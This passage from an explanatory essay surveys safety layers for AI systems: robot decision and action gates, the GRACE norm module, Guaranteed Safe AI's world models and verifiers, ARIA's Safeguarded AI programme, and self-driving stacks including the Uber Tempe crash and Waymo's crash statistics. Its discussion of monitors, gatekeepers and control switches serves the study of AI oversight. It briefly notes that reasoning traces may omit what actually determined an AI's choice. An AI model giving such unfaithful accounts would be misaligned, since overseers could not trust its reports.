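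That 57% was also measured without the data checks, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks. A rule can restrict an email-sending command because the command's meaning is clear, but a click at a certain position might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Some tasks, such as following the instructions in a document, don't suit the design at all, because the planner would have to read the document to know the steps.

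### Two gates on a robot

A braking layer can prevent a collision, but it cannot recognise a dangerous plan, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate gates for robots that rely on large general models. A *decision gate* screens plans and can reject them or ask the user for clarification. An *action gate* adjusts or blocks commands just before they reach the motors. Neither gate should share training or parameters with the models it checks, and no command should be able to bypass them.

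In one example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. In the proposed design, monitoring software turns the danger into a minimum distance from the child that the action gate can enforce. The robot keeps 1 metre away instead of the usual 0.3 metres, slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther from the child. The decision gate rejects the plan only if the action gate cannot maintain that distance. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would instead make the decision gate reject the plan, leaving the robot standing there with the pan.

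This would make the robot more useful, but it makes one gate depend on the other. If the robot misjudges the child's position, the action gate will enforce the wrong region, and the decision gate will already have approved the plan. The action gate is close to Simplex, while the decision gate is a learned evaluator with a veto and has the same weaknesses as others of its kind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that independence may be hard to achieve because models from different sources can share training data. They also expect the decision gate to be slow, so the action gate may have to impose cautious limits while it waits.

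The paper argues from illustrative cases and reports no experiments on the complete design, so it gives no evidence of how many dangerous plans the decision gate would catch or how often it would block safe ones.

### A separate component for norms

GRACE puts the rules about acceptable behaviour in a separate component. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) objects that most agents use one unreadable calculation to decide both what would achieve the goal and what is permissible. In GRACE, the *Moral Module* uses explicit logic to work out which kinds of action are permissible. The *Decision-Making Module*, which may be a language model, picks an action of one of those kinds. The *Guard* checks the chosen action and can block it.

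The rules in the Moral Module are reasons with priorities, so a stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it. A human adviser can correct the rules case by case. Jahn and colleagues use an imaginary therapy assistant as an example, though they stress that they are not endorsing this use of AI. The assistant starts with two rules, which are to protect sensitive data and, with higher priority, to follow the patient's stated wishes.

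A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the assistant follows the privacy rule and tells nobody. The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds a third rule, which requires reporting such risks and overrides privacy. Next time, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule conflicts with the rule about the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two. The Moral Module therefore permits either action and leaves the decision to the Decision-Making Module. If that module decides to report the risk, the Guard can still check that it is calling an emergency number.

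People can read and correct these rules, which is an advantage over preferences buried in a trained network. But in the example, the learned component makes the hardest decision because the rules don't settle it. The logic also needs facts such as "harm is foreseeable", which some component has to infer from what the patient wrote. If that component misses an indirect hint, the reporting rule never applies, just as the braking rule fails when the reported distance is wrong.

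The team cites two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. A full version is still in development. The team plans to test how much the moral guidance reduces performance, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and whether the system can use advice from real overseers.

### Proof before action

The most ambitious safety layer would let a powerful AI system act only after a proof that the action is safe enough. Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, which places formal checks around one powerful component, is a design of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the wider family. Their 17 authors include Bengio and Russell. Every design in the family has three parts:

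- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For the warehouse robot, the world model might allow for people walking in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The specification might set a limit of one in a million per hour on the risk that the moving robot comes within 1.5 metres of a person. The planner could use any method to find a route, but the robot would follow it only if the verifier showed that the risk stayed below the limit.

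Proofs are useful here because they can be much easier to check than to find. Steve Omohundro describes a *gatekeeper* that accepts an AI system's solution only if it comes with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper can be simple even if the system that wrote the proof is complex.

Unlike LeCun's cost function, the specification must be one that the system can satisfy completely. Once a plan is safe enough, the planner gains nothing by searching for one with a better safety score. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition to reduce the pressure to overoptimise. The planner may still search hard for plans that do well on its task, and some of those may exploit mistakes in the world model.

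The paper ranks world models from level 0, where the system has no world model, to level 5, where it needs none because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, engineers have proved that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. A system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of social behaviour.

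Specifications have a similar scale. At level 1, people judge safety by intuition. At level 3, they write formal rules for a few tractable properties, such as collision avoidance. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification, which would capture everything people might want in every context.

### Whether anyone can verify a world model

A proof about a world model applies to the real world only if the model is accurate enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach has not solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend that effort analysing the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such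 rules, engineers would struggle to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave three replies. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

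(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the warehouse robot's model makes ten predictions a second and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, this guarantees at least a 96% chance of staying safe for an hour and a 75% chance for an eight-hour shift. The actual chances could be much higher, because most wrong predictions wouldn't cause an accident. But ε has to come from tests or other evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't establish it.

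The second reply is that the most worrying AI systems could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require predicting the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a good argument that such a model could exist, but not that people could check it. An accurate model inside an unreadable network would only be at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. The verifier also has to consider every way a plan might cause harm, whereas a dangerous system needs only one plan to work.

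Their third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This seems right, and it answers the claim that formal methods are uniquely vulnerable. But it does not show that writing out the assumptions is worth the effort, which is closer to what Hatfield-Dodds disputes.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, developed the answer further in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model must be *sound*, meaning that all its claims are true, but it need not be exact. For example, a proof can rely on a model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, designers need not predict where a worker will walk if the proof covers every path the worker could take.

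A model that allows for a wider range of human movement makes the robot more cautious. If people move at no more than 1.5 metres per second, a robot driving at 2 metres per second has to start braking 2.85 metres away to avoid contact with someone walking towards it. If the model also allows for people running at 3 metres per second, the distance rises to 4.5 metres, and the robot will spend far more of its day stopped or slowed. It is not clear what a useful cautious model would be for a chatbot. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

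Omohundro suggests avoiding such models where a simpler rule will do. For a machine that makes DNA, he proposes a gatekeeper that allows only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The software does not have to predict which sequences are harmful, because people decide that beforehand. The machine cannot make a new sequence until the board approves it.

Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs. If observations stop matching the world model, a trustworthy backup takes over, essentially as in Simplex. A critic replied that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee, and called the whole programme "vaporware". The first complaint seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can detect signs that the model is wrong. The charge of vaporware was harder to answer at the time. Another commenter replied that the paper was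 less than a year old and that funded projects would test its ideas, but agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

Learned world models may become easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version alongside it for use in proofs. It cites research showing that the error this simplification introduces can be measured. Measuring it would give engineers some of the evidence they need, although it may reveal little about situations the agent has never encountered.

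### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

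The programme has since dropped much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled funding for a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

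ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but they did. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Ammann directs the programme.

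*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI agents to produce proofs about important software and hardware. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

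Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because a program's behaviour is much easier to define than a person's. There is also a precedent in an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, where formally verified software withstood sustained attempts to break it, including on a crewed helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of human work, which AI could now reduce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to check those with particular care.

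Physical systems remain a longer-term aim, for which Ammann suggests a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. This is the arrangement Sha described in 2001, except that the main controller may now be a neural network and AI agents may write the proof.

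## Self-driving cars as a test of the design

Some self-driving cars already have a learned main controller and a separate component that checks it, much as Ammann suggests for physical systems. Few modular AI systems have as long a public record. Early designs relied heavily on written rules. One of them failed in 2018, and investigators could reconstruct the failure to a fraction of a second. Developers have since come to use trained networks for much of the driving, and one company has published crash rates for hundreds of millions of driverless miles.

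### The classic driving stack

Engineers call the chain of components that drives a car its *stack*. The classic version has five:

1. *Detection* finds objects in the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) and labels each one, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian.
2. *Tracking* links detections over time, so that two shapes seen a tenth of a second apart become one object with a speed and a direction.
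3. *Prediction* forecasts where each object will go. It does part of the world model's job.
4. *Planning* compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest cost.
5. *Control* turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

A typical cost function for a path p is

C(p) = w₁·collision risk + w₂·traffic violations + w₃·discomfort + w₄·delay,

where engineers choose the weights w₁ to w₄. Discomfort usually depends on acceleration and on *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Hard limits can also veto a path. The collision term depends on the predictions, so if the prediction component wrongly expects a cyclist to stay in the next lane, driving straight on has almost no collision cost.

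### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the self-driving system's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the components produced in the last seconds before the impact.

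| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
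| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around it; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the stack had trouble predicting her path. It based the prediction on her earlier positions and an assumed goal, which depended on how it had labeled her. It generally predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, but it gave an object labeled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the prediction component also stopped using the object's earlier positions.

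The woman had been crossing towards the car's lane for three seconds when the stack first labelled her a bicycle. Because the label was new, the prediction component ignored her earlier movement, and a tenth of a second later it predicted that she would ride along the lane next to the car's. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the stack assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

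A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away, could still have prevented the crash. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres.

By the time the stack detected the emergency, only about 22 metres remained. Avoiding the crash now required harder braking than the limits allowed, and in such cases Uber's design suppressed braking for one second so that the stack could verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the stack still could not avoid the crash within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake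 hard just to make a collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and by a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced this only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force. Uber later let the force build up four times as fast, which would have brought the impact speed down to about 23 mph.

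### Finding the faults

The stack reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the components largely did what their designers had specified, but information was lost between them. The table lists each loss with the change that the NTSB says Uber made afterwards.

| Interface | What was lost | Uber's later change |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking to prediction | The object's earlier positions, each time its label changed | Prediction keeps them when the label changes |
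| Labels to prediction | The possibility that a person means to cross away from a crosswalk | Prediction includes this as a possible goal |
| Planning to brakes | One second after the stack recognised the emergency | The car brakes immediately, even if only to soften the impact |
| Stack to operator | Any warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | A second person rides in the car, and a camera system warns an inattentive driver |
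| Volvo's emergency braking to brakes | All its commands, because it was switched off | It stays on, with rules for which system has priority |

The last row describes a missing safety layer. The Volvo came with its own radar and camera system that could brake for pedestrians, but this system switched off whenever Uber's stack was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a fairly simple component with its own sensors could have made up for several faults in the complex stack.

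The readable structure helped investigators trace the failure to particular rules, because the stack recorded labels, predicted paths and plans separately. Uber could then change those rules and test the result. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Despite this structure, nobody had fixed the faults beforehand. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan. Readable records do little to prevent accidents unless someone has the job of examining them and the authority to stop the tests.

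The human check also failed. The operator looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that usually drives well.

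### Tesla replaces the written planner

Uber's fixes improved the rules, but someone still had to think of every goal a road user might have. A network trained on recorded driving can learn patterns in how road users behave without anyone listing them. Tesla took this approach with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which it released widely in early 2024. According to the company's release notes, a single end-to-end network for city streets replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code.

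This removes the fault that discarded the woman's history, because no written rule ties an object's past to its label. It also leaves engineers without a rule they could find and correct. Tesla's cars still show nearby vehicles and people on a screen, but a network can display a pedestrian correctly and steer according to something else. After a crash, engineers could add similar examples to the training data and retrain the network. They would then have to test whether the change worked and whether it made the car worse in other situations.

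### Waymo trains the components together

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has chosen a design between Uber's and Tesla's. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main components:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and outputs objects, their meaning and learned vectors. It supports fast reactions.
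- A *driving VLM*, or vision-language model, uses camera images and general knowledge from Google's Gemini to interpret rare situations. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear, this component can prompt the car to turn around.
- A *world decoder* takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

Waymo's components exchange learned vectors, and error signals cross their interfaces during training, so the system avoids Uber's practice of forcing everything through a short list of labels. The model also produces structured outputs that people and ordinary software can use, such as objects and the layout of the road. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies the paths the model generates. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows much the same arrangement, with the vision-language model also producing written rationales.

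The structured outputs restore some of the information Uber's investigators had. They don't show everything that influenced a path, because the vectors, like the bird classifier's unlabelled numbers, may contain information that isn't in the list of objects. If the car brakes for no visible reason, the cause may not be on the list.

Waymo does not specify whether the validation layer follows written rules or is learned. The protection the layer adds depends on where its information comes from. The world decoder supplies both the paths to be validated and signals for validating them, so if the decoder misses a pedestrian, both could fail to account for that person. A layer that also read the lidar data directly would catch some of those errors.

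The same concern applies to Waymo's testing. Its driver, simulator and *critic* all come from the same foundation model. Unlike LeCun's critic, Waymo's reviews driving and flags mistakes. The critic finds poor driving in the logs, the company generates better alternatives for training, the simulator tests the retrained driver, and the critic checks the improvement. A blind spot in the shared model could survive the whole cycle. Real crashes provide an independent check, because a collision leaves evidence whether or not the critic would have flagged the driving beforehand.

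### Nvidia runs two stacks

Nvidia, which supplies driving systems to carmakers including Mercedes-Benz, pairs a learned driving stack, Alpamayo, with a classical one. According to Turing Post, Nvidia executive Ali Kani said that Alpamayo learns to drive end to end from data, while the classical stack runs in parallel to provide redundancy, verification and explicit guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the system's components.

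The evaluator selects which stack drives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when he presented the system in January 2026 that Alpamayo drives when the evaluator has high confidence that it can do so safely, and that the classical stack takes over otherwise.

This design resembles Simplex, except that Sha's switch tests whether the simple controller could still recover, while this one tests how confident the learned model is. A confidence test can let through mistakes that the model makes confidently. The classical stack also has to take over in unusual situations, which is where written assumptions about road users' goals failed in Tempe. The design would be safest if the evaluator handed over early enough that the classical stack only had to slow down or stop, without understanding the scene in detail.

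Newer versions of Alpamayo also explain their choices in text. Nvidia says the reasoning trace that Alpamayo 2 Super produces with a path should help engineers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action. Uber's log served the same purpose, and its entries were the inputs to the next component, but a reasoning trace, like other written reasoning, may leave out what determined the path. Engineers could test this by changing the scene. For example, if a pedestrian is the reason given for braking, they could remove the pedestrian and check whether the path changes.

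### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. The company compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. It weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

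| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact, so they don't cover errors in the comparison. The first interval is wide because it is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. A crash isn't counted as serious until Waymo obtains the police report.

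The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. That category includes cars hit from behind, which a careful driver can't always prevent.

The figures come from Waymo itself, though the crash reports are public and the method has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. An outside study supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, used crash reports from 2021 to 2024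 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city. Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 76% fewer in Phoenix. It had 4% more in Austin, but the sample there was small.

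Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Tesla's driverless cars from public reports. In July 2026, IIHS noted that Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage. Tesla does publish crash figures for its driver-assistance software, but a person supervises those cars, so the figures measure the person and the software together. A good record might mean that the network rarely makes dangerous mistakes or that drivers correct them in time. The Tempe crash shows that supervision can also fail when the software makes a dangerous mistake.

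### Why these figures cannot rank the designs

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that a jointly trained system can drive safely on the streets where it operates. It is much weaker evidence that structured outputs or a validation layer improve safety, because Waymo's cars differ from others in many ways.

Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider Waymo's data limited because its cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in interpreting a difficult scene. The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a cautious driver with no special architecture would also do better than the benchmark.

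Another difference is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside who could be injured. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty miles probably explain only a small part of the reduction.

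The vehicles' age probably explains little as well. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

Even comparing Waymo with itself wouldn't show how the architecture affects safety, because its crash rates combine all the software and hardware versions that have driven without a human driver. The totals don't reveal how much safer the cars became when Waymo changed a particular component. The IIHS study also ended a year before the company published its description of the current model.

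A direct road test of two architectures would need a great many miles. Suppose Waymo ran both in identical cars on the same streets, and the first had Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the second had a 20% lower rate, each would need to drive about 530 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly twice what Waymo's whole fleet had driven by June 2026. If the second had half the first's rate, about 70 million miles each would be enough.

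Simulation is far cheaper and lets researchers change one component at a time. nuPlan, a public benchmark from the driving company Motional, tests competing planners on the same recorded traffic scenes, with a simulated car following the paths they produce. A planner built mainly from written rules beat learned planners to win its 2023 competition. It included a neural network, but the network adjusted only the later part of each path, which had little effect on how the simulated car drove.

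That result shows that written planning rules could still compete with learned ones in 2023 when the planners had good information. nuPlan supplies objects already labelled and tracked, so it leaves out the interface that lost the woman's earlier positions in Tempe. It also cannot measure the main advantage Tesla and Waymo seek from end-to-end training, which is to let the planner use details that a list of objects would omit. A fair test of the whole design would give both systems the same raw sensor readings, training data and computing power, and would include people who behave in ways the designers did not expect.
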